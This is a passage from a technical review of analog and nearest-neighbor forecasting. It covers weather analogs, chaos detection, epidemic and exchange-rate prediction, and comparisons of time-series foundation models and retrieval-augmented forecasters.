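The drawback is that the method assumes linear dynamics, so that a combination of states develops into the same combination of their successors. Suppose instead that each value turns into its square. Subtracting a past state of 2 from a past state of 3 exactly matches a target of 1. The successors are 4 and 9, so the forecast is 5, but the true outcome is 1. With an ordinary analog, a close match at least ensures a good forecast over a short interval. A constructed analog can match perfectly and still fail, because its component states may lie far from the target, where the system behaves differently.

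Weights can also become very large when the past states are nearly alike. If the two years in the ocean example had been (2, 1) and (2, 1.1), matching (1, −1) would have required weights of 15.5 and −15. An independent error of 1 mm in each rainfall figure would then become a typical error of about 22 mm in the forecast. Forecasters prevent this by adding a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights,

$$\alpha = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top x,$$

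and accepting a slightly worse match in return.

Because the weights are a fixed matrix times $x$, a constructed analog that draws on the whole library is a linear regression with the same slopes everywhere, like the S-map at $\theta = 0$. Van den Dool showed that constructed analogs were conclusively better than natural analogs at estimating surface weather in the United States from a map of the upper air at the same moment. The test did not involve forecasting, so it did not show how well the weights carry over to the future.

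The linear assumption is most plausible for large, slow anomalies, and forecasters at the American Climate Prediction Center have used constructed analogs to forecast seasonal sea-surface temperature. But under this assumption, reversing the sign of every anomaly today exactly reverses the forecast. The method therefore treats El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, as the mirror image of its cold counterpart, La Niña, even though the strongest El Niños are larger than the strongest La Niñas.

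### Ten mediocre matches

The United States Navy needed forecasts three to fifteen days ahead to route ships, but computer models then had no skill beyond a few days. *Automated Long Range (Analog) Forecast Model* (McConathy and Thormeyer, 1974) describes the system that the Navy's weather center in Monterey, California, built to produce them. The first version, which started in 1969, looked for the single past map that best matched the current one over the whole Northern Hemisphere. The best correlations averaged only 0.70 to 0.75 for large-scale features, and the forecasts beat persistence and climatology only occasionally.

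In July 1970 the center began averaging ten analogs instead. The computer searched 28 years of maps for those within 30 days of the same calendar date, which gave about 1,680 candidates. It scored each one by its correlation with the current map at two levels of the atmosphere, kept the best 40, and rejected those whose previous ten days differed too much from the ten days before the current map. It then chose the ten best of the rest. The forecast for day five was the point-by-point average of the ten maps from five days after those analogs.

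The average resembled the current map more closely than any of its ten members did, usually by 0.10 to 0.20 in correlation. A short calculation shows why. Suppose each analog has a correlation $r$ with the target, and the parts that don't match are independent from one analog to the next. The average of $k$ analogs then has the correlation

$$r_k = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1 - r^2)/k}}.$$

For $r = 0.7$ and $k = 10$ this is 0.95. The Navy's averages reached only about 0.85 for large-scale features, probably because the mismatches were not independent. McConathy and Thormeyer note that the candidates tended to be wrong in the same part of the hemisphere.

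The denominator of the formula is the strength of the averaged pattern relative to a real one. Here it is 0.74, so highs and lows should be about 26 percent too weak. In practice, most were 10 to 30 percent too weak. The forecasts also captured only about half of the large-scale changes in intensity, and they could not show extremes at all, including the violent storms a navy would particularly want to be warned about.

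| | Beat persistence, 1970–72 | Beat climatology, 1970–72 | Beat persistence, 1972–74 | Beat climatology, 1972–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–5 | 75% | 81% | 84% | 97% |
| Days 6–10 | 91% | 29% | 93% | 51% |
| Days 11–15 | 90% | 19% | 93% | 29% |

The first two columns cover 192 forecasts and the last two cover 164. The improvement followed a change in November 1972, when the center began using the noon map instead of the midnight one. The noon map contained more data and was from the same hour as the maps in the library. McConathy and Thormeyer estimated that after the change the system had skill over climatology out to eight days or more, but for days six to ten as a whole it beat climatology only about half the time. Its wide margin over persistence at longer range means little, because persistence is easy to beat at that range.

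The Navy also tested Garriott's old idea of matching several days of development rather than one map. Over 50 weekly forecasts, the center's verification score was 0.466 with no check on the previous ten days, 0.465 with the usual check, and 0.400 with the strictest one. The strictest check added features to match, as extra lags do in delay embedding, so the center had to use maps that resembled the present less closely.

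Choosing the ten best of the 40 candidates with hindsight would have doubled the score to 0.974. Some of that gap is luck that no selection rule could capture, because in any group of 40, some maps will happen to be followed by the right ones. But the gap also suggests that similarity over the whole hemisphere was a poor guide to which analogs would stay similar.

### Drawing analogs at random

An average of ten maps is too smooth to be real weather. An *analog weather generator* avoids this by drawing one neighbor at random at each step, as Paparella and colleagues did. Repeated runs give many different sequences, each made up of real past days.

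Yiou and Déandréis built one from daily maps of sea-level pressure since 1948. At each step, their program chose among the 20 nearest analogs, favoring those from near the same calendar date. It produced 100 sequences for every forecast, and the researchers used these to obtain the temperature at five European weather stations and an index of the westerly winds over the North Atlantic. For temperature, they matched pressure only over western Europe, another use of a smaller region.

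Yiou and Déandréis tested the generator on the years 1970 to 2010 and found positive skill against both persistence and climatology at every range from 5 to 80 days, but they forecast the average over the whole period, not the weather on its last day. If only the first ten days were predictable, those days would still make up an eighth of an 80-day average and could give it some skill. They say that the generator cannot outperform numerical weather prediction, and they offer the generator as a more demanding baseline than persistence or climatology.

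### Matching forecasts instead of weather

McConathy and Thormeyer expected computer models to overtake their system. They thought analogs would then be most useful for translating the models' forecasts into actual weather. Hamill and Whitaker developed a way to do this in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs* (2006). They searched a library of past *forecasts* for ones that resembled today's, then looked up the actual weather on the days those forecasts were for.

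Such a library requires *reforecasts*, forecasts for past dates that a weather center makes by running one fixed version of its model over many years. Hamill and Whitaker had 25 years of them, with 15 runs for each day. To forecast rainfall in a small area, they averaged the rainfall predicted by the current day's 15 runs at each of 16 surrounding grid points, about 250 km apart. They compared this pattern with forecasts from the other years for dates within 45 days of the same calendar day. The probability of more than 10 mm of rain, for example, was the share of the closest past forecasts that were followed by more than 10 mm.

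This needs few dimensions because the physical model starts from the state of the whole atmosphere, so the rainfall it predicts for one area already reflects the distant weather that will affect that area. The analogs only have to show how the model's local forecasts tend to go wrong. They also don't have to stay similar to the target for several days. The forecaster matches two predictions made the same number of days ahead and uses the weather observed on the day the old prediction was for, so chaos has no time to enlarge the mismatch.

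Each forecast had about 2,200 past forecasts to draw on. If these were independent, the approximation $(k/M)^{1/D}$ would place the 50 nearest within 15 percent of the full radius in two dimensions, 39 percent in four, and 69 percent in ten. The method therefore works only if the local rainfall pattern has few independent features.

Hamill and Whitaker scored the forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain above the threshold as 1 and anything else as 0. The *Brier skill score* compares the average of these squares with the average for a climatological forecast. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that only matches climatology scores 0.

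| Method | 2.5 mm, day 1 | 2.5 mm, day 3 | 2.5 mm, day 6 | 25 mm, day 1 | 25 mm, day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 15 model runs | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.26 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Analogs matched on rainfall | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Analogs matched on rainfall, temperature and wind | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Analogs matched on rainfall rank, smoothed | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
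| Logistic regression | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

For light rain, the analog forecast six days ahead was as good as the raw model's forecast for the next day. The raw model was easy to beat, since it was a low-resolution 1998 version that predicted drizzle far too often. But *New Experimental PQPF products from CDC* (Whitaker, Hamill and Wei) reports that the corrected forecasts also beat those of the American weather service's then-current model, in some cases by two to three days of lead time.

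*Logistic regression*, which fits one smooth curve to the whole library instead of searching for neighbors, did about as well as the analogs. Most of the gain therefore came from having 25 years of consistent forecasts and observations to learn from. Analogs are more convenient in that a single set gives probabilities for every rainfall threshold, while the regression needs a new fit for each one.

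Matching temperature and wind as well as rainfall slightly lowered the score for the first day. Shrinking the search area from 16 grid points to 4 made little difference on the first day but lowered the score for light rain on the sixth day from 0.087 to 0.079. A six-day forecast can place a storm several hundred kilometers from where it will be, so a small search area may not include it.

The analogs also tended to be too dry. Light rain is much more common than heavy rain, so forecasts slightly drier than today's outnumber slightly wetter ones in the library. Hamill and Whitaker reduced this bias by replacing each amount with its rank among all the forecasts, which evens out the number of slightly drier and slightly wetter forecasts. But when today's forecast is wetter than any in the library, every analog is still drier.

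Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, applied the same idea to a single model run and to one weather station at a time. Their distance between today's forecast $F$ for time $t$ and an old forecast $A$ for time $t'$ is

$$d = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i} \sqrt{\sum_{j=-1}^{1} \left(F_{i,\,t+j} - A_{i,\,t'+j}\right)^2}.$$

The outer sum runs over a few predicted variables, such as wind speed, wind direction and temperature, each divided by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and multiplied by a weight $w_i$. The inner sum covers three successive times, so that a forecast of rising wind doesn't match one of falling wind. The observations that followed the best matches form the *analog ensemble*, which gives a range of possible outcomes from a single run of the physical model.

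In tests at 550 American stations, the analog ensemble predicted wind and temperature up to two days ahead at least as well as logistic regression, using only 12 to 15 months of past forecasts. Alessandrini, Delle Monache and colleagues (2016) extended the method to hurricanes in *Probabilistic Prediction of Hurricane Intensity with an Analog Ensemble*.

A year of forecasts is enough for ordinary weather but not for rare events. *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues using reforecast data sets* reports that small libraries were adequate for light rain and for temperature at short range, while decades of reforecasts were particularly helpful for heavy rain and for temperature at longer range. Decades of reforecasts take a lot of computing, and they go out of date when a weather center improves its model. The old model's errors are then no longer a reliable guide to the new model's,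 so the center has to produce the reforecasts again.

### Simulated libraries

Good observations of the tropical Pacific cover only about a dozen El Niños. A climate model can simulate hundreds of years with recurring El Niños, and every simulated month can serve as a library state. The forecaster finds the simulated months that most resemble the ocean today and uses what followed them in the simulation as the forecast. With these *model-analogs*, forecasters can increase $M$ without waiting for more observations.

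In 2018, Hui Ding and colleagues introduced model-analogs for forecasting El Niño. They searched long runs of four climate models to forecast tropical sea-surface temperatures up to a year ahead for the years 1982 to 2015. The forecasts were about as good as those made by starting the same models from observations, which takes a lot of computing. One reason is that a model started from the observed ocean soon drifts toward its own slightly different climate. A model-analog avoids this drift because it starts from a state that the model reached by itself.

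*Using Deep Learning to Identify Initial Error Sensitivity for Interpretable ENSO Forecasts* (2024) defines each state by sea-surface temperature and sea-surface height, which partly indicates how much warm water lies below the surface. It measures the distance between states over the tropics, from 30° south to 30° north, and bases the forecast on the 30 nearest states. Adding winds or cooler latitudes to the distance lowered the forecast skill, even though both can influence El Niño. Every region counted equally, so the additions made it harder to match the tropical ocean.

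Simulated states help only as far as the model behaves like the real ocean. As the simulation gets longer, the mismatch shrinks in proportion to $M^{-1/D}$, but $\delta$, the error from differences between the model's rules and the real ones, stays the same.

In five dimensions, a library 100 times longer reduces the mismatch by a factor of 2.5, say from 0.5 to 0.2. Replacing observations with simulations is then certain to help only if the model's error, $\delta$, is below 0.3. Forecasters remove part of $\delta$ by comparing the simulated states' departures from the model's average with the present state's departure from the observed average, but this doesn't correct errors in how those departures develop.

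Neural networks that learn from simulations have the same weakness. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) notes that many of them need so much data that only large collections of climate simulations can supply it, and that they can inherit those simulations' biases.

### Learned distances

If ten features vary independently but only three affect the outcome, a forecaster who knows which three needs 1,000 past states instead of 10 billion to find a match within a tenth of each feature's range. Giving a feature zero weight in the distance removes it from the match, so well-learned weights lower $D$ to the number of features that affect the outcome.

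Fraedrich (2007), in *Forecasting*, describes an early analog method for predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones near Australia. Each state consisted of 12 numbers that recorded a storm's recent motion and latitude over one day. An algorithm weighted these numbers to minimize the error of analog forecasts for past storms. Adding further variables made the forecasts worse. In a related experiment, combining a physical model with an empirical forecast built from analogs and regression reduced one- and two-day position errors by 15 to 20 percent compared with the better of the two alone.

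For global maps with thousands of grid points, Jamin Rader and Elizabeth Barnes used a neural network to learn the weights in 2023. *AI-informed model-analogs for understanding subseasonal-to-seasonal jet stream and North American temperature predictability* (2025) explains the training of a slightly modified version:

1. Take two maps from climate simulations and multiply both by the same grid of weights, called a *mask*.
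2. Compute the difference between the two weighted maps.
3. Compare it with the difference between the two simulations some time later in the region of interest.
4. Adjust the mask so that small weighted differences now go with small differences later.

The weights must average 1, so the network can give one region more weight only by giving another less. A thousand simulated states provide about 500,000 pairs for training, though far fewer are independent because each state appears in 999 of them. After training, the forecaster uses these weights as a mask in an ordinary analog search.

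The researchers tested the method on summer temperatures in California and the Midwest and on winter winds over the North Atlantic, from a few weeks to two months ahead. It beat persistence, climatology and analogs chosen with conventional distance measures. *Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework* (2025) extends the range to ten years. Its learned masks beat two simpler choices, weighting all parts of the globe equally and matching only the region of interest. They also beat forecasts from physical models started with current observations.

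Using a single mask assumes that the same places matter whatever the present state. In the 2024 El Niño study, a trained network produced new weights for each target. For forecasts 9 to 12 months ahead, this improved on the unweighted search by about 10 percent when the targets and the library came from the same climate model. With real observations as targets, the gains depended on the season in which the forecast started.

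That gap is a reason for caution with all these methods, because a network trained on simulations learns which regions matter in the simulated climate. If the climate model exaggerates the influence of the North Pacific on American summers, the mask will too. The forecaster can at least look at the mask and the chosen analogs, whereas a network that outputs only a temperature is harder to inspect.

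### Where forecasters use analogs now

Analogs no longer compete with physical models at forecasting the daily weather map. Neural weather models now do part of that work, though they have trouble with record extremes. Analogs may still be competitive at forecasting rainfall over the next few hours. Yiou and Déandréis cite a 2015 study of North America in which analogs of recent rainfall outperformed numerical prediction.

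Forecasters often use analogs to correct and interpret the output of physical models. Alessandrini and colleagues list wind and solar power among the applications of the analog ensemble. In its training material, NOAA suggests that forecasters use reforecast analogs when they suspect that a rare heavy rainfall is coming. *Fast Retrieval of Weather Analogues in a Multi-petabytes Archive using Wavelet-based Fingerprints* (Raoult, Di Fatta and colleagues, 2018) mentions using analogs to add local detail to coarse model output, assess the risk of severe weather, and manage the effects of weather on railways.

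Analogs have also become a way to search weather archives. Raoult and colleagues reduced each map of a region about 1,700 km across, centered on the British Isles, to 32 bits. Sixteen bits record which cells of a four-by-four grid lie above the map's average, and the other sixteen record the average. For 80 percent of temperature maps, less than 4 percent of the archive was a closer match than the one the search returned. For rainfall, which is patchier, the figure was 18 percent. *Fast retrieval of weather analogues in a multi-petabyte meteorological archive* (Raoult, 2020) reports that the system went into service in the European Union's Copernicus Climate Data Store, where users can sketch a weather pattern and get the dates of similar weather.

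The new forecasting methods of 2025 are mostly for predicting weeks to years ahead. At that range, physical models lose much of their advantage, and a forecaster needs to match only the slow, large-scale features of the ocean and atmosphere.

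## How nearest-neighbor methods perform on other time series

Weather forecasters could turn to the equations of the atmosphere when analogs failed. People who forecast epidemics, plankton or exchange rates usually have no equations they trust, and often no data beyond the series itself. They can build states by delay embedding and search the series' past for neighbors, but they don't know in advance whether the system's effective dimension is low enough for this to work. Since the 1980s, researchers have therefore used neighbor forecasts both to predict a series and to learn what kind of system produced it.

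### Telling chaos from noise

A chaotic series follows fixed rules even though it can look random, so what happened after similar states helps to predict it. Farmer and Sidorowich (1987) showed this in *Predicting chaotic time series* by fitting a simple local rule to the delay vectors near the target. Their short-range forecasts worked on solutions of the Mackey–Glass equation, in which the rate of change depends on both an earlier value and the present one. The forecasts also worked on data from two fluid flows, one heated from below and one between rotating cylinders.

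A longer record improves forecasts from a local linear fit more than forecasts copied from the nearest neighbor, because the fit's error shrinks with the square of the distance to the neighbors rather than in proportion to it. In two dimensions, a record 100 times longer reduces the copied forecast's error by a factor of 10 and the linear fit's by a factor of 100. In ten dimensions, the factors are only 1.6 and 2.5.

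In 1990, Sugihara and May used such forecasts to distinguish chaos from a regular cycle measured with error. They took the first half of a series as the library, forecast the second half with simplex projection, and computed the correlation between forecasts and outcomes at each lead time. The correlation should fall with lead time in a chaotic system, because the neighbors drift away from the target, but stay level for such a cycle. If the cycle accounts for 80 percent of the variance and measurement error for the rest, a perfect forecast of the cycle has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ with the measurements at every lead time.

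As expected, accuracy on artificial series fell steeply with lead time for a simple chaotic equation and stayed level for a sine wave with added noise. Sugihara and May then tried monthly counts of measles and chickenpox cases in New York City. Accuracy fell with lead time for measles but not for chickenpox, so they concluded that measles was chaotic and that chickenpox followed an annual cycle with added noise. Counts of marine phytoplankton off California looked like a mixture of chaos and measurement error.

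But declining accuracy alone doesn't prove chaos, because forecasts of red noise also get worse with lead time. If each value retains 90 percent of the one before, the best possible forecast has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome one step ahead, 0.59 five steps ahead and 0.35 ten steps ahead. Tsonis and Elsner (1992), in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, proposed looking at how the forecast error grows instead. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, whereas in a random walk, where each step is independent of the last, the error grows with the square root of the lead time. The random-walk error is therefore only four times as large after 16 steps as after one.

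Random disturbances to the system itself accumulate and push similar states apart, as chaos does. For example, an infected traveler who starts a new measles outbreak changes every later case count, whereas a miscounted case affects only one data point.

### Surrogate data

Researchers can guard against these mistakes by running the same forecasts on artificial series that share the original's rhythms but have no nonlinear rule behind them. They call these series *surrogate data*. The usual way to make one starts by writing the original series of $N$ values as a sum of waves:

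$$x_t = \bar{x} + \sum_k A_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{N} + \phi_k\right).$$

The researcher keeps the amplitudes $A_k$, replaces every phase $\phi_k$ with a random one, and adds the waves up again. The new series has the same autocorrelation as the original, so a linear forecast should do equally well on both. Randomizing the phases removes any rule that depended on how the waves lined up.

The researcher then forecasts the original and, say, 19 surrogates with the same neighbor method. If a linear random process produced the original, the original has a one-in-twenty chance of being the most predictable of the 20 series.

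Popovich divides the forecast error on the surrogates by the error on the original and requires a ratio above 2 before treating a series as deterministic. The ratio was about 17 for Lorenz's convection model and 1.0 for white noise, whose successive values are independent. It was 1.1 for a strongly autocorrelated noise, although the standard estimate gave that noise a dimension of only 1.4. Provenzale, Smith and colleagues had already discussed random processes that produce finite estimates of dimension in *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series* (1992).

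Passing the test rules out a linear random process, but a nonlinear random process can also pass. Paparella and colleagues suggest a stricter comparison, using surrogates made by drawing random analogs from the series. These surrogates keep much of the series' nonlinear structure as well as its randomness. If a test for chaos cannot distinguish the real series from the surrogates, the claim of chaos is doubtful.

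The test can also miss real determinism. In a strongly periodic series, the surrogates keep the period and are nearly as predictable as the original, so the ratio stays low. A forecaster may still predict such a series very well from its past.

### The Santa Fe laser

In 1991 the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, held a competition in which researchers from several fields applied their methods to the same data. Gershenfeld and Weigend (1993) explain that new forecasting techniques had given unreliable results and were hard to compare with established methods.

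The most popular series was the light intensity of a laser, whose swings grew, suddenly shrank, and then began to grow again. Contestants were given 1,000 readings and had to predict the next 100. *Time Series Prediction by Using a Connectionist Network with Internal Delay Lines* (Wan, 1994) describes the winning entry, a neural network. Tim Sauer's local linear model, a refined form of neighbor forecasting, came a close second. In later comparisons on other stretches of the series, the local model did better than the network.

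Neighbor methods suited the laser series because the laser has an effective dimension of about two, the readings contained little noise, and the oscillations repeated many times. Smith (1993), in *Does a Meeting in Santa Fe Imply Chaos?*, obtained good forecasts from only four readings, each a whole number from 0 to 255. He got better results by changing the spacing between readings with the state of the laser, using readings four steps apart during small oscillations and consecutive readings during large, irregular ones.

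The collapses were much harder to predict. The 1,000 readings contained only two, so forecasters had just two past cases from which to predict when the next would come. Smith's local nonlinear forecast followed the oscillations well but missed the collapse. A forecast that copied the nearest neighbor began following a single past stretch of the series in fewer than ten steps, and its predicted collapse came two cycles late.

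Smith also doubted that the 1,000 readings showed chaos. The series was clearly nonlinear, but he found little evidence that small differences grew. He thought a simple model might explain most of the behavior. If so, some of the success that contestants credited to their methods came from the regularity of the laser.

### Exchange rates

Nearest-neighbor methods have been of little use in forecasting exchange rates, even though these have much longer records than the laser competition offered. In *Nonparametric exchange rate prediction?* (1990), Francis Diebold and James Nason tested the method by applying a form of local linear regression to the dollar rates of ten major currencies after 1973, when governments let those rates float. Out of sample, it generally failed to beat persistence, which economists call a random-walk forecast.

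Economists already knew that exchange rates do not follow a simple linear process, because large changes tend to follow large changes. This pattern helps predict the size of a rate's next move but not its direction. Two weeks can be close neighbors on every measure, yet the rate can rise after one and fall after the other.

A short calculation shows how noise of this kind defeats a neighbor forecast. Let $p$ be the share of the variance of next week's change that a perfect forecaster could predict. If the actual change has variance 1 and an average near zero, predicting no change gives a mean squared error of 1. Averaging the successors of $k$ perfectly matched neighbors gives

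$$(1-p)\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right),$$

because the average still contains $1/k$ of the noise variance. With $p = 0.01$, the neighbors win only if $k$ is at least 100. Fourteen years of weekly data contain about 730 changes, so the forecaster would have to use the nearest seventh of the whole library, and these states are unlikely to match the target closely. For a series like the laser, with $p$ near 0.99, a single close neighbor would already reduce the squared error to 0.02.

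### Influenza

Cécile Viboud and colleagues applied Lorenz's idea to influenza in *Prediction of the Spread of Influenza Epidemics by the Method of Analogues* (2003), using weekly reports of influenza-like illness from French doctors going back to 1984. They looked in earlier years for sequences similar to the most recent weeks, then combined what had followed those sequences into a forecast. For forecasts one to ten weeks ahead, this method was more accurate than a linear autoregressive model, which predicts each value as a fixed weighted sum of earlier ones.

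Nearest-neighbor forecasting suits influenza because most winters bring one epidemic that rises and falls over a few months. The last few weekly counts give the epidemic's current size and growth rate, which largely indicate how far along it is. A linear model with fixed weights is worse at predicting the turn from growth to decline.

Eighteen years of reports contain more than 900 weeks but only about 18 epidemics. An epidemic larger than any of the 18, or one that begins in summer, has no close analog.

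### The dispute over the correct model

Forecasters usually use neighbors as a substitute for equations, but the ecologists Charles Perretti, Stephan Munch and George Sugihara argued in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data* (2013) that neighbor forecasts can be better even when the equations are available. They generated noisy, nonlinear series from four population models and compared two forecasting methods. One used the correct form of the equations, with parameters estimated from the data. The other used delay embedding and neighbors, with only the past values of a single series. They repeated the comparison on seven laboratory series of flour beetle populations.

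The nearest-neighbor method gave the most accurate short-term forecasts. The equations did worse because the standard algorithm used to fit them, which explores parameter values by random steps, often produced values far from the true ones.

Florian Hartig and Carsten Dormann replied in the same year with *Does model-free forecasting really outperform the true model?* They argued that the statistical method had produced biased estimates because the dynamics were chaotic. They removed the bias with a simple change to the method, and this reversed the result.

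Chaos makes parameters hard to estimate from a long series. If errors double at every step, a parameter that is wrong by one part in a million can produce a simulated population unrelated to the data after about 20 steps, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. Over 50 steps, nearly correct values fit no better than badly wrong ones, so the fit cannot guide a search toward the correct values if it starts elsewhere. A neighbor forecast avoids this problem because it does not have to reproduce the whole series.

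Hartig and Dormann's objection refutes the claim in the original paper's title, because a correct model with correct parameters cannot forecast worse on average than a method that has to estimate the same rule from scattered examples. Perretti and colleagues replied in *The true model myth*, and in practice ecologists do not have the true equations. The experiment still supports the more modest conclusion that a good model with badly estimated parameters can forecast worse than nearest-neighbor methods. Forecasters can also combine the two approaches. Hamilton, Berry and Sauer (2015), in *Predicting chaotic time series with a partial model*, use equations for the part of a system they can model and neighbor-based reconstruction for the rest.

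### Copying as a test for neural networks

Researchers have since repeated the same comparison with neural networks in place of equations. A *time-series foundation model* is a neural network trained on a huge collection of series from many fields so that it can forecast a new series without further training. The user supplies a stretch of recent values, called the *context*, and the model predicts the values that follow.

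*Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) compares six such models with a simple neighbor forecast. The algorithm takes the last few values of the context, finds the most similar earlier stretch by Euclidean distance, and copies whatever came next. If the copy reaches the end of the context before the forecast is long enough, the algorithm repeats the copied values. The idea came from one of the models, Chronos, which often forecasts chaotic series this way.

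The main test used 135 simulated chaotic systems, each with three to six variables. Each method received 512 values of one variable and predicted the next 300. Copying had a lower average error than any of the foundation models and reproduced the long-run distribution of states better. Copying used about one-millionth as much computation as Chronos.

Zhang and Gilpin also measured how long forecasts from five of the methods stayed accurate with noisy data. They measured this in *Lyapunov times*, where one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

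| Forecaster | Accurate for, with 0.1% noise | Accurate for, with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the best match | 2.17 | 1.04 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.89 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Several of the foundation models failed by predicting smaller and smaller swings until the forecast settled near the average. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this failure in TimesFM and Time-MoE to training that minimizes squared error. Once the phase of a copied oscillation is unrelated to the phase of the real one, the copy has twice the squared error of a constant forecast of the average, even though it looks more like the real system.

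The ranking of methods can depend on the error measure. On recordings of human heartbeats, nearest-neighbor copying had the lowest average absolute error, 0.62 against 0.68 for the best foundation model, Moirai. But Moirai had the lowest squared error, 0.85 against 0.92 for copying. Copying was the most accurate method on measurements from 28 coupled electronic circuits. On a simulated turbulent flow, two foundation models were slightly better than copying by both measures.

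These results apply to models available in 2025 and mostly to systems that suit nearest-neighbor methods, with few dimensions and rules that never change. Chronos did better than copying when the context was short, partly because it can continue a local trend even without a similar earlier example. Zhang and Gilpin recommend copying as a baseline, not as a replacement for the networks, because a network that cannot beat it has arguably failed to learn how the system works.

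They also suggest why language models trained only on text can forecast numbers. These models develop internal circuits called *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Several of these circuits together could match a longer sequence of numbers and copy the number that came next, which is a nearest-neighbor forecast.

### Adding retrieval to a trained forecaster

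A foundation model can search only the context it receives. Since late 2024, several groups have given forecasting networks access to a larger library, which they call *retrieval-augmented* forecasting. The network makes its own prediction and also receives the successors of similar past states. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, built one of the simplest versions, RAFT:

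1. Subtract the last value from the recent stretch of the series and from every past stretch of the same length, so that only the shape matters.
2. Rank the past stretches by their correlation with the recent one and keep up to 20.
3. Average their successors, with weights that rise exponentially with the correlation.
4. Feed this average and the recent values into a linear network, which learns from past data how much to rely on each.
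5. Add the last value back to the result.

RAFT also searches smoothed copies of the series, in which each value is an average over two or four time steps, to find similarities in slower movements.

Researchers measure what retrieval contributes by comparing a model's error with and without it. Han and colleagues did this with artificial series in which a distinctive pattern appeared one, two or four times in the training data and again in the test data. Retrieval reduced the squared error by 14.7 percent for patterns that appeared once in training and by 9.2 percent for those that appeared four times. When each pattern was a stretch of random walk, the reductions were 31.5 and 16 percent. Such a pattern has no internal rule for a network to learn, so the best way to predict how it continues is to find the earlier copy.

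This experiment deliberately repeated a random stretch of data. Real exchange rates also resemble a random walk, but they don't repeat earlier stretches, so there is no match to retrieve.

On real data the gains are usually smaller. *QuiZSF* (2025) includes features of similar series in a language model's prompt. *Unlocking the Value of Text* (2026) tests retrieval of similar series as a simple alternative to its own method, which also uses text.

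| Test | Effect of retrieval on the error |
|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, artificial patterns | 9 to 32% lower |
| Han and colleagues, retrieval added to another network, four series from electricity transformers | 0.3 to 23% lower |
| *QuiZSF* | 3 to 5% worse performance when removed |
| *Unlocking the Value of Text*, climate data | 1% lower |
| *Unlocking the Value of Text*, data on social conditions | higher |

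A network given similar past stretches might improve simply because it has extra inputs, so some researchers also test it with stretches chosen at random. *TimeRAF* (2024) found that random retrieval gave the forecaster no useful information and could make it worse. *Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2026) likewise found random retrieval consistently worse than its own selection method. The improvement therefore comes from the similarity of the neighbors. Han and colleagues also found that data sets with closer matches tended to have more similar successors, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

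Much recent work is on choosing better neighbors. *TimeRAF* trains its search to select the past series that most improve the forecast. This worked better than using a fixed formula to pick the most similar series. *Semantics-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2026) matches series by their descriptions as well as their numbers. Its squared error was 2.6 percent lower than RAFT's on average.

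Accuracy also depends on how a network combines the neighbors with its own forecast. *TS-RAG* (2026) reports that simply attaching the retrieved sequences to the input, as developers do with text for language models, worked poorly for numerical forecasters. Its 2.6 percent improvement over RAFT came partly from a learned component that sets how much weight the retrieved series get.

RAFT had the lowest squared error on six of ten standard data sets in a comparison with nine other networks. The exceptions include exchange rates and influenza-like illness, both discussed above. Three other networks did better on daily exchange rates, but Han and colleagues did not include a random walk, so it is unclear whether any of the networks beat that baseline, which Diebold and Nason failed to beat. On influenza-like illness, the best network had about 29 percent less squared error than RAFT. Those forecasts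 ran 24 to 60 weeks ahead, often into the next winter, while Viboud and colleagues forecast at most ten weeks ahead.

### What separates the successes from the failures

A system's effective dimension determines how much a longer record improves the forecast. Zhang and Gilpin measured this by giving their copying algorithm longer and longer contexts. The error one step ahead shrank roughly as $L^{-1/D}$, where $L$ is the context length and $D$ is the effective dimension, and the measured rates agreed well with the estimated dimensions of the different systems.

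Noise does little harm as long as it is smaller than the distance to the nearest neighbor. Increasing it from 0.1 to 1 percent shortened the useful range of copying only from 2.17 to 2.10 Lyapunov times, but 10 percent noise cut it to about half. Local linear fits need cleaner data, and *Locally linear prediction* recommends them when the data follow a smooth rule to within about 5 percent.

Unmeasured variables act like noise, and a longer record does not remove their effect. Frogé and colleagues made their wind-tunnel library so large that adding to it no longer improved the forecasts appreciably. Some error remained, possibly because a single probe cannot capture a three-dimensional flow. Exchange rates may be an extreme case, since traders react to news that is not in the record of past prices.

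A record is long enough only if it contains many repetitions of the event to be forecast, and measuring more often does not add repetitions. Zhang and Gilpin kept the context at 512 values but spaced them more widely, so that it covered about 51 Lyapunov times instead of 10. The useful range of copying rose from 1.4 to 4.7 Lyapunov times. By the same standard, the laser record was long for predicting the next oscillation but very short for predicting a collapse.

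Stability is harder to check, because a test on held-out data from the same period cannot reveal a later change. Subtracting the last value, as RAFT does, corrects for a series that has drifted to a new level but still moves in the old way, but it does not help if the movements themselves have changed. The choice of library matters for the same reason. *TS-RAG* (2025), a different system from the one of the same name above, improved its forecasts with all four libraries tested, but a library from the same field as the target gave the most consistent gains. A forecaster may notice a change only when the errors suddenly grow. Smith found an anomaly in the continuation of the laser record by checking whether the data remained consistent with one another, and suspected that a sensor had failed.

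## Case-based forecasts of human affairs

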